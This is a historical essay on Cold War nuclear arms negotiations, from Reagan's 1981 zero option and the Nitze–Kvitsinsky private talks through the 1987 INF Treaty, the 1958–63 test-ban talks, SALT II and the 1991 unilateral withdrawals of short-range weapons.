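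Two other officials described a plan for the talks to fail. Peter Swiers, who worked on the proposal at the State Department, recalled the delegation's original instructions in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories. He said the delegates were to present the zero option and, if the Soviets turned it down, go home so that the deployment could begin. Somebody then added a phrase that let the delegates hear what the Soviets had to say. Thomas Graham, a member of the delegation, said the administration made the proposal to ensure that the talks would fail.

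Others denied it. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed many of the officials for an article in Boston Review, found that they disagreed about the intention behind the proposal but all linked it to the antinuclear protests in Europe. Perle remembered struggling to persuade Weinberger, who wanted the missiles deployed and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later wrote that she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it.

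Graham misremembered details. He placed the announcement in the wrong speech and said the Soviets had about 1,200 SS-20s, several times the actual number. Perle had his own proposal to defend. The October minutes are better evidence because they were written at the time. They show that Weinberger expected a refusal but thought he would gain either way.

Reagan himself seems to have meant the offer. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, say it genuinely expressed his dislike of nuclear weapons, although the Pentagon treated it as public relations. Members of the same government could therefore differ over whether a proposal was a joker or a sincere offer. Swiers pointed out that a total ban would also be easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors would struggle to count mobile missiles, but under a ban they could prove a violation by seeing just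 one.

### The walk in the woods

Nitze thought the zero option was a good opening position, but he did not expect Moscow to accept it. By the summer of 1982 he feared that Western European governments would lose their nerve and refuse the missiles before they arrived, leaving him with nothing to trade. Reagan had authorised him to explore any chance of significant movement, and Nitze interpreted this broadly.

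In mid-July Nitze met his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, outside Geneva for a walk in the woods. Nitze had brought four papers. One made the case for a single package containing everything an agreement would need. Another listed six assumptions, the first being that Moscow would not accept zero. The other two set out possible concessions to Soviet concerns and fifteen elements of a compromise. The two men sat on a pile of felled trees while Kvitsinsky read and commented on the papers.

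The package they arrived at would have worked as follows:

- NATO would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles.
- The Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s facing Europe, to a level that matched the American force. The ceiling usually quoted is 75 launchers each. An American launcher held four cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so this meant 300 American warheads against 225 Soviet ones.
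- British and French forces would not count.

Under the proposal, Moscow would not have faced the Pershings, and Western Europe would no longer have faced most of the SS-20s. The method resembled what negotiators call the one-text procedure, in which both sides criticise a single shared draft instead of exchanging rival plans. But Nitze had drafted the text himself, and neither the White House nor the State Department had seen it.

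Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, complained on 29 July that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions. He worried that Nitze had undercut the zero option by showing the Soviets that an American negotiator would discuss something else. In Graham's account, the military chiefs nevertheless favoured the package at first, and Reagan was inclined to accept it. When Perle, who had been out of town, found out, he got Weinberger to ask for another meeting and attack the deal. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver".

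On 15 September Reagan decided to keep pressing for zero. In a secret White House directive, *Private INF Exchange* (1982), he objected that the Soviets would keep fast ballistic missiles while the United States would have only slow cruise missiles. He left the private channel open, but said that Moscow should suggest an alternative if it still refused zero. The objection about speed was serious, although *Time* reported long-standing doubts about whether the Pershings had much military purpose, since other American missiles already covered their targets.

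The State Department also opposed the package. Swiers thought it would be too hard to verify, and he worried about the allies. President Carter had persuaded Schmidt to support deploying the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill people with radiation while sparing buildings, then changed his mind and left Schmidt politically vulnerable. The West German government had since committed to the zero option at Washington's insistence. A secret retreat from zero would have embarrassed West Germany again, which made Reagan's public proposal harder to abandon, even though many of his officials had never expected to achieve it.

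Less is known about the decision in Moscow. Edward Rowny, who led the American side in the parallel talks on long-range weapons, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets rejected the package before Washington did. He had thought the deal a mistake and was relieved when it failed, so he had some reason to attribute the refusal to Moscow. Graham recalled only that neither negotiator mentioned the package when the talks resumed. One likely reason for a Soviet refusal is that the package would have approved new American missiles in Europe when protesters might still have kept all of them out.

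### Competing for West German voters

Yuri Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982. That month CIA Director William Casey warned Reagan that Moscow would soon make "an unacceptable but publicly appealing offer" and then blame American inflexibility for the failure of the talks.

In December 1982 Andropov offered to match the British and French missile forces. The Soviet Union would keep 162 SS-20s, with 486 warheads, within range of Western Europe, and NATO would cancel its entire deployment. The offer came less than three months before the West German election of 6 March 1983, and in January the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spent four days in West Germany promoting the Soviet position. The offer posed the same problem for Washington as before, because it would leave no new American missiles in Europe and would count British and French weapons.

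The White House set up a task force under a former advertising executive to explain its position to Europeans. Secretary of State George Shultz, Haig's successor, had warned Reagan in December that allied governments could not withstand the pressure against the missiles unless Washington made reasonable proposals. On 18 March Reagan wrote in his diary that Nitze should offer an interim cut "while still claiming zero is our ultimate goal".

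He announced at the end of the month that the United States would deploy fewer missiles than planned if the Soviet Union reduced its warheads to an equal number worldwide. The offer was close to what Haig had wanted in 1981. Shultz later said that Europeans would accept the deployment only if they believed a real negotiation was going on. Gromyko rejected it within days. The offer would still have brought some American missiles to Europe, ignored the British and French forces, and limited the SS-20s in Asia as well.

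### The walk in the park

At dinner in Nitze's Geneva apartment on 26 October 1983, Kvitsinsky told him that if NATO cancelled its missiles, Andropov would reduce the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140 and stop adding to the 117 in Asia. Kvitsinsky then asked why Nitze did not suggest equal reductions on both sides.

Under the proposal described in Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, the United States would cancel its 572 missiles and the Soviet Union would remove 572 warheads in Europe, which by Kvitsinsky's calculation would leave the Soviets with 120 SS-20s. A few days later, Nitze asked whether the Americans could give up 472 missiles and keep 100. Kvitsinsky replied, "It is 572 or nothing."

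On 13 November they met again in Geneva's Botanic Garden. Kvitsinsky said he had instructions to tell Nitze that if the American government proposed these equal reductions, his government would accept them and set aside the British and French forces for the time being. Nitze promised to pass this on, but said he was certain that Washington would not present a Soviet proposal as its own.

Nitze feared that Moscow would leak the formula and attribute it to him, so that when Washington refused it, Europeans would think the Americans had disowned their negotiator again. At his suggestion, American officials warned the allies on 15 November. Two days later, Soviet ambassadors in five Western European capitals delivered letters announcing that Nitze had made a new proposal. The letters left out the Soviet concession on British and French forces. Nitze confronted Kvitsinsky on 19 November, but Kvitsinsky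 insisted that the proposal had been American.

Time magazine could not determine whether Kvitsinsky had made a sincere attempt that his own government then disowned, or had helped to set a trap. Both governments thought it mattered who had proposed the formula. A formula that left NATO with no missiles would have divided the allies far more if people believed it was an American's idea. Nitze and Kvitsinsky had no agreed record of who had suggested what, so each government could tell its own version.

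The West German parliament approved the Pershings on 22 November. The Soviet delegation walked out the next day.

### The offers compared

Each side's proposals differed less from one another than the public argument suggested. Every Soviet offer would have left NATO without any new missiles, and every American offer would have left the two countries with equal numbers.

| Proposal | New American missiles in Europe | Soviet missiles |
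|---|---|---|
| **Soviet freeze, with cuts** | None | Up to 300 missiles and bombers in Europe by 1990 |
| **Zero option, November 1981** | None | None anywhere |
| **Walk in the woods, July 1982** | Cruise missiles only | A much smaller SS-20 force to match |
| **Andropov, December 1982** | None | 162 SS-20s facing Europe |
| **Reagan, March 1983** | Fewer than 572 | Equal warheads worldwide |
| **Andropov, October 1983** | None | About 140 SS-20s facing Europe |
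| **Walk in the park, November 1983** | None | About 120 SS-20s facing Europe |
| **Treaty of December 1987** | None | None anywhere |

The only Soviet departure from this pattern was the walk-in-the-woods package, which Moscow never adopted. Nitze's question about keeping 100 missiles directly tested whether the two governments' terms overlapped, and in late 1983 they apparently did not.

### Gorbachev's plan of January 1986

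The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March. He met Reagan in Geneva in November. On 14 January 1986 he sent Reagan a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, and published it the next day without waiting for a reply. The Soviet embassy later printed it as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times.

In the first stage the superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear weapons and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up short-range weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also banned weapons in space. The ban was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to develop defences against ballistic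 missiles.

Gorbachev was serious about his 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, though it looked like propaganda. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few officers on the Soviet General Staff. These officers thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that the offer would win publicity and strengthen the Soviet position in the talks. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. A Gorbachev aide compared this reasoning to that of the Pentagon officials behind the zero option. By adopting a plan his own generals had written, Gorbachev made it harder for them to oppose deep cuts.

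Reagan called Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons "a hell of a propaganda move" and resented having only a day's notice. Weinberger wanted to make no new move, while Shultz wanted to answer with an American plan for abolition. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) shows that Reagan refused to dismiss the plan as a stunt and sent envoys to consult the allies, most of whom disliked it. His reply on 22 February took up only the medium-range missiles, and Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed his offer. In April he asked visiting members of Congress why they did not test him by accepting it if they thought it was propaganda.

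### Reykjavik

Gorbachev then proposed a quick meeting with Reagan, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Officials normally settled the text of a summit agreement in advance, but this time they had settled nothing. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, Shultz recalls that both delegations agreed to tell the press nothing until the talks were over. He also brought officials from every agency involved and briefed them after each session, mainly to stop them from leaking.

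Gorbachev opened by handing Reagan a paper with proposals on every subject. He offered to halve long-range weapons, eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, and stop counting British and French forces. By the second day he had also accepted deep cuts to the SS-20s in Asia. This was most of what Reagan had asked for in 1981. But Gorbachev offered it only as part of a package in which the United States would confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories", and the meeting ended without an agreement.

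On 30 October the Soviet leadership decided that it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, but agreed not to reveal this until the Americans had explained what they meant by a laboratory. Shultz wanted American negotiators to discuss exactly which tests a treaty should allow. Weinberger persuaded Reagan not to permit any new limits, so the Americans never began the discussion that the Soviets were waiting for. Hunt and Reynolds report that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, therefore never disclosed the concession. The two sides might still have failed to agree on tests in space, but they never found out how close they were to a full agreement.

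### Untying the package

On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to separate the medium-range missiles from SDI. The package "only ties our hands", he wrote, because Washington could present it as the final Soviet position and do nothing. He also argued that Gorbachev had to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles soon if he wanted one on long-range weapons while Reagan was president. The Soviet leadership agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. By then Soviet scientists had convinced him that SDI was less of a threat than he had feared.

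The United States now found it hard to refuse, because it had told Europeans for years that it wanted zero. Shultz thought reversing that position would be "political dynamite". Weinberger had expected to give up nothing by making the proposal, but it had publicly committed the United States to sign.

The Soviet Union resolved several of the remaining problems by giving more than the United States had asked for. In Moscow in April 1987, Shultz wanted to limit missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 in service and the United States had none. Gorbachev offered to scrap his. Shultz's instructions required him to argue that the United States had a right to build some first, and an incredulous Gorbachev replied that he wanted to eliminate such missiles.

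Gorbachev also agreed to include the Oka, a new missile that his army had tested to only 400 kilometres. Akhromeyev would have objected, so Gorbachev invited him to the meeting only after settling the matter with Shultz. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Soviet documents show that the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, so the American demand was more reasonable than the generals admitted. In late May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister and many other senior officers.

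In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles in Asia too. Reagan had promised the Japanese prime minister that a treaty would not simply move SS-20s east of the Ural Mountains. A worldwide ban fulfilled that promise and made cheating easier to recognise. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, removed another obstacle in August by agreeing to give up his country's older Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads.

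The two sides almost reversed their positions on inspections. In the early 1980s American officials had asked for inspectors on Soviet soil, and many of them thought Moscow would never agree. In March 1987 the Soviets proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Americans were unwilling to accept that much on their own territory. The final treaty still had stricter inspections than any earlier US-Soviet agreement.

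Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range missiles and 957 shorter-range ones, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169. More than two-thirds of the 2,692 missiles destroyed were Soviet.

### Why zero succeeded the second time

Many Western officials credit NATO's firmness for the treaty. Brookings (2016) says that constant consultation between the United States and its allies kept the alliance resolute, and also credits new priorities in Washington and Moscow. The deployment certainly made the zero option more valuable to Moscow. In 1981 Reagan was offering to cancel missiles that might never arrive. By 1987 the United States had 309 cruise missiles in Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*. It also had the Pershings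 there, which Gorbachev had called "a gun pressed to our temple". Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet officers who supported the treaty did so mainly to remove them.

But the Soviets did not quickly back down after the deployment. They stayed out of the talks for more than a year, and their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought Reagan's belligerence had only hardened his government's position. Fear of the Pershings also does not explain why Gorbachev gave up so many missiles that had no American counterpart.

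Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the Soviet concessions to Gorbachev's own priorities. He believed the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and the military was taking perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of national output. He also stopped insisting on numerical equality, because he saw the treaty as a step towards ending the Cold War. Soviet planners had made this position somewhat easier to defend by privately concluding in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would make their own plans for a conventional advance impossible. The timing supports this explanation, since every major Soviet concession came after he took power. The explanation is also compatible with NATO's firmness, because the NATO deployment gave him something to gain from eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles, and his new priorities made him willing to make the necessary concessions.

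Wittner gives more credit to the protesters, who failed to stop the missiles but influenced what Reagan proposed. Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to a peace campaigner that the zero option came from the movement's banners. Congress, under similar pressure, paid for only 50 of the 200 new long-range missiles that Reagan wanted, and senators expected serious arms talks in return. Gorbachev told his colleagues that untying the package would be a response to world opinion. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) credits both the protesters and the two leaders. But in 1983 the same protests gave Moscow a reason to hold out, because it could hope to stop the missiles without giving up its own.

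Hunt and Reynolds emphasise the four summits between 1985 and 1988, where the two leaders came to trust each other and often overruled their advisers. Reykjavik drew out Soviet concessions that years of formal talks had not. Yet the private meeting of 1982 had also produced a compromise, and both governments dropped it. Gorbachev broke the deadlock in 1987 by publicly announcing that he would separate the missiles from SDI. This was a change of procedure, but he made it partly because SDI frightened him less than before, so the effect of the procedure is hard to isolate.

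Some historians doubt that Washington became as cooperative as this account implies. *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the parallel talks on long-range weapons, argues that the United States competed for military advantage throughout and used the language of stability to justify doing so. The unequal cuts of 1987 fit that view, although Gorbachev chose to offer many of them.

The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia followed immediately. Von Hippel adds that the Trump administration was eager to match China's land-based missiles in Asia, which the treaty did not limit.

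## Three negotiations that survived a one-sided opening move

The 1987 missile treaty had to wait for a new Soviet leader. In three other cases, one government opened with a move that suited itself, and the two sides still reached a result, though they had to leave out something important each time. They agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and to limits on long-range weapons in 1979, and both withdrew their short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

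### The conference of experts and the moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series, and the Americans were about to begin one. CNA quotes Eisenhower's irritated reply that Moscow was promising "in bold headlines" not to test and adding "in small type" that it might. He went ahead with the American series and had the weapons laboratories fit in extra tests in case he decided to stop testing afterwards.

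Neither side could sensibly sign a test ban without knowing whether it could detect a violation, so they first put that question to scientists at a conference of experts in Geneva, held from 1 July to 21 August 1958. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. He thought it was in effect a conference between the West and the Soviet Union.

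Over 30 sessions, according to Physics Today, the experts studied how to detect explosions from sound waves in air and water, tremors in the ground, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, so they determined how many control posts the system would need. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gives the recommended number as 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships, spaced between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart.

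The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower welcomed its finding that governments could supervise a ban, especially because the Soviet experts agreed (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He offered to suspend American tests from 31 October while diplomats negotiated a treaty. The experts had left the diplomats to decide who would staff the posts and how often inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

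Both governments hurried to test while they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more on 1 and 3 November, after the pause was supposed to start. Eisenhower chose to overlook them. The moratorium that followed was an understanding between governments, with no signed text or inspectors, and it lasted almost three years.

The experts' findings did not hold up as well. By January 1959 American scientists had analysed their last underground tests and concluded that the proposed system could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons (the force of 20,000 tons of TNT), not the 5 they had expected. A bomb bigger than the one dropped on Hiroshima might therefore be mistaken for an earthquake. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an adviser saying that the new data were much more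 reliable than those behind the experts' report. At the same meeting, officials discussed which disagreement would look best in public if the talks broke down. In February Douglas Dillon, a senior diplomat, told the White House that "propaganda has now moved into the ascendency".

Eisenhower then tried a second round of technical talks, expecting Moscow to refuse. Moscow accepted but told its scientists to dispute or ignore any evidence that pointed to more inspection, and the talks failed. Experts had been useful in 1958 because neither government yet knew which answer it needed, but a year later both knew.

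The two sides still narrowed their differences. In April 1959 the United States proposed banning only atmospheric tests as an interim step. Khrushchev called this "deceptive to the world", but ten days later he offered to accept a limited quota of inspections on Soviet soil. In early 1960 Eisenhower proposed to ban all tests except underground ones too weak to identify. Khrushchev agreed to the outline if everyone also stopped the weaker tests for four or five years without verification, and Eisenhower was willing to accept two. Then in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled the matter collapsed.

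John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 wanting a nuclear test ban treaty. In June he met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy then told congressional leaders that the main question was now how to end the talks so that Moscow took the blame. The State Department and its Moscow embassy discussed immediately offering to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, so that the Soviets would be seen "turning down a reasonable proposal".

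On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, then publicly offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no inspections, which Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. American officials had thought of the offer as a way to shift blame, but it was close to the treaty all three governments signed two years later.

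### Three inspections or eight

An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. Distant instruments could usually locate the tremor but could not always tell what caused it. The West therefore wanted inspectors to visit some of the unexplained sites each year. Time's *Russia* reports that the West first demanded 20 visits and came down to 17 and then 12, while Moscow insisted three were enough. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its acceptance of inspection altogether.

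In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy to offer two or three inspections a year. He said this would help Kennedy get a treaty through the Senate. When the news came out, Time magazine wrote that he had removed the biggest obstacle to a treaty. But Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American figure. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four inspections would be enough.

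Dean denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), writing that Kuznetsov had asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and that he had answered "emphatically no". When they met again just after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. To explain what "small" meant, Dean said the West wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, or 12 a year if the Soviet estimate of 60 such tremors was right. He thought better instruments might lower the figure towards eight to ten. Kuznetsov said that Moscow would never agree to that.

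Dean was defending himself in this letter, so it isn't neutral evidence. The conversation he describes would also have been easy to misremember, because the two men were discussing two numbers at once, inspections and detection stations, and the Soviets wanted two or three of each. Dean says he reported to Washington afterwards that he had asked for eight to ten *stations*. The two men also meant different things by an inspection. Kuznetsov offered visits by invitation, whereas Dean wanted inspectors to have an unquestioned right to go. Neither side seems to have given the other a written summary.

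By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The gap was small, but Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, a visiting American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three on the understanding that this would settle the matter. He said the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. Kennedy needed a number that two-thirds of the Senate would accept.

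To roughly estimate what the extra inspections were worth, suppose 60 tremors a year remain unexplained, inspectors choose sites at random, and they always find the evidence when they pick the right site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 5% | 23% |
| **7** | 12% | 47% |
| **12** | 20% | 69% |

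Real inspectors would do better than this because they would go to the most suspicious sites. Seven inspections would have deterred a series of secret tests much more strongly than three, but even seven would not reliably catch an isolated test. The number of tremors was also uncertain. American and British specialists estimated in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) that existing Western instruments would detect about 125 shallow tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and that the full Geneva system would detect about 1,000 because it would register weaker ones.

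Dean had a more practical objection to a very low quota. With only two or three visits a year, he argued, a government would always want to hold one back, so it would really have only one to use.

### Kennedy's speech and the partial ban

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also said he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech.

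Khrushchev replied on 2 July, in East Berlin. He would not admit inspectors, whom he called spies, but he would sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments could detect such tests from abroad, so the treaty would need no inspections. The talks opened on 15 July and finished in ten days. The negotiators worked largely from a draft that the West had offered the previous August and Moscow had refused. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

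The Moscow talks were well set up, with few delegations, a short text and negotiators who had their leaders' trust. But much had changed since 1961. Both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests and had less need for another. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. Moscow was quarrelling openly with China, so it had less reason to protect its reputation there. American documents collected by the National Security Archive show concern about world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. These interests made both governments willing to accept a smaller treaty, and after five years of argument they knew what to leave out of it.

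### The cuts that Carter took to Moscow

Fourteen years later an American president rejected a smaller treaty that was nearly ready. The second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) dealt with missiles and bombers that could reach one superpower from the other. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford had agreed to limit each side to 2,400 of these missiles and bombers. Up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs, which are multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the delegations then drafted much of a treaty but could not agree on American cruise missiles or on a new Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, which Moscow said could not reach the United States.

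President Jimmy Carter thought the Vladivostok ceilings would merely make the arms race official. In a speech at the United Nations on 17 March 1977, he said he would prefer deep cuts and a freeze on new weapons. Four days later his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, privately outlined the plan to the Soviet ambassador. *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (Dobrynin, 1977) records that Dobrynin immediately told Vance the plan offered no real basis for agreement and asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange. The new American ambassador in Moscow, Malcolm Toon, had also warned Vance that "this bird won't fly," according to his recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

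Vance handed over both proposals in Moscow on 28 March anyway. The Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), gives them in full. Carter's preferred proposal would have lowered the Vladivostok ceilings by up to a quarter, banned new land-based missiles, and cut the Soviet force of very large missiles from 308 to 150. The other was to sign a treaty on the Vladivostok terms and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later.

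Carter called the larger plan fair and balanced, and Vance pointed out that the United States would also have to give up weapons to get down to 2,000. But the most painful cut fell on missiles that only the Soviet Union had. In return, the United States would abandon the M-X, a large missile it had not yet built, and limit its land-based missiles with MIRVs to 550, the number it already had. In his zero option of 1981, Reagan would similarly ask Moscow to give up existing weapons if the United States cancelled planned ones.

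Gromyko objected to the method as well as the terms. He asked whether the next American government would also throw everything the two countries had agreed on "into the bin". He rejected the smaller proposal too, because it would have left American cruise missiles without limits.

Vance expected objections to particular numbers, and perhaps a counter-proposal. Instead, on the evening of 30 March, Brezhnev rejected both proposals as "unconstructive and one-sided" and offered no alternative. The State Department's *January–May 1977* quotes this account from Vance's memoirs.

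The failure then became a public quarrel. That same day Carter described his plan to reporters and confirmed that he intended to "hang tough", although he admitted he did not yet know why the Soviets had refused (*SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, 1977). Gromyko called a press conference in Moscow the next day and accused the Americans of seeking a one-sided advantage. David Aaron, a White House official who had backed the deep cuts, later complained that Vance had told the press the talks were a great failure (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). By 3 April both leaders had committed themselves publicly, and, according to the American Presidency Project, reporters were asking whether Brezhnev could still back away from what he had said.

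### A treaty in layers

Dobrynin visited the State Department again in early April. His car entered and left through the parking garage, and the appointment was not on Vance's published schedule, according to The Press' *Quiet start to new arms-cuts talks* (1977). Under American guidance held in the National Security Archive, officials were to keep stating in private that they preferred the larger plan, and to draw out a more specific Soviet critique and counter-proposals.

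Vance and Gromyko met in Geneva on 18 May. The State Department record says Vance suggested that they "think out loud together" before anyone presented a formal proposal. Gromyko complained that Washington had commented on the Moscow talks with "lightning speed" and forced his government to answer. Vance then suggested dividing the subject among three documents with different lifetimes. Gromyko disliked this at first and wanted a single treaty. Two days later Vance accepted a Soviet idea to make one of the three a short protocol attached to the treaty, and Gromyko agreed to the treaty and protocol.

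The final framework put each disagreement where it did least harm:

- A treaty lasting until 1985 kept the structure of the Vladivostok deal, with somewhat lower ceilings.
- A protocol, which would expire at the end of 1981, placed temporary limits on disputed weapons such as cruise missiles and mobile land-based missiles.
- A joint statement of principles committed both sides to seek substantial reductions in the next round, which was where Carter's deep cuts went.

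Brezhnev could say he had defended the Vladivostok accord, while Carter could say he had improved on it. Carter had told reporters in March that he didn't want to offer pieces of his plan because the Soviets would pick the parts they liked and keep bargaining over the rest. The Soviets did roughly that, but Carter also got some of what he wanted.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's larger plan, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
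|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile launchers and bombers** | 2,400 | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| **Launchers for missiles with MIRVs** | 1,320 | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Land-based launchers for such missiles** | No separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| **Very large Soviet missiles** | No cut | 150 | No cut, but no increase |

Negotiators took much longer to settle the numbers than the framework. NZPA's *Unscheduled summit talks ‘save S.A.L.T.’* reported that Carter's meeting with Gromyko at the White House in September 1977 produced a breakthrough, including a cut of perhaps 10 per cent in the overall ceiling. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

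### Two announcements in 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with their short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Both had thousands of these weapons, including artillery shells, mines and warheads for small missiles, which armies and navies kept close to where they might fight. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, the Soviet republics began to break away, and some of the weapons were on their territory.

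On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all the nuclear warheads for its short-range ground missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons, including nuclear cruise missiles, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush took long-range bombers off alert and asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

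Gorbachev answered on 5 October that the Soviet Union would destroy its own nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and submarines and store the nuclear warheads of its air-defence missiles. He took Soviet bombers off alert and announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He also proposed that both countries withdraw the nuclear bombs assigned to their front-line aircraft, but Bush kept some American bombs in Europe.

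Bush and Gorbachev didn't need a treaty because each could give the orders to his own forces, and neither was asking for anything only the other could supply. A treaty would probably have come too late. The two governments had just spent nine years negotiating cuts in long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union had less than three months left. Bush gave up little he wanted to keep. Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so most of the territory that American nuclear shells in Germany could reach was now friendly. Gorbachev had good reason to get small, portable weapons back under central control.

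The announcements avoided a great deal of argument, for example over cruise missiles at sea. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) recounts that Moscow had wanted to limit these missiles in the treaty on long-range weapons, and Washington had replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. In July 1989 Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past a cruiser in the Black Sea and detected the single warhead on board. Even so, the two sides managed only a political promise to deploy no more than 880 missiles each. In the autumn of 1991 both presidents simply ordered the nuclear ones ashore.

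### Osgood's steps and Etzioni's reading of 1963

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had recommended something like this three decades earlier. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he argued that two frightened governments could reverse an arms race in the way they had started it, by reacting to each other. This was GRIT, the theory that Evangelista later tested against the Soviet troop cuts of the 1950s. Osgood's instructions to a government were quite specific:

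1. Announce a small step of restraint in advance, explain that it is meant to reduce tension, and invite the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing.
2. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and make sure that it can see the result.
3. Keep going for a while even without an answer, because a suspicious opponent may take time to believe it.
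4. Take bigger risks only after the other side has responded, and never give up the forces needed to deter an attack.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Kennedy had, in effect, tried this out. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he traced what followed Kennedy's speech at American University. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union was halting production of strategic bombers. Moscow stopped blocking a plan to send UN observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped contesting the status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. The two governments agreed to set up a hot line between their capitals, and then agreed to the test ban. Etzioni concluded that symbolic gestures had lowered tension enough for real negotiation to begin.

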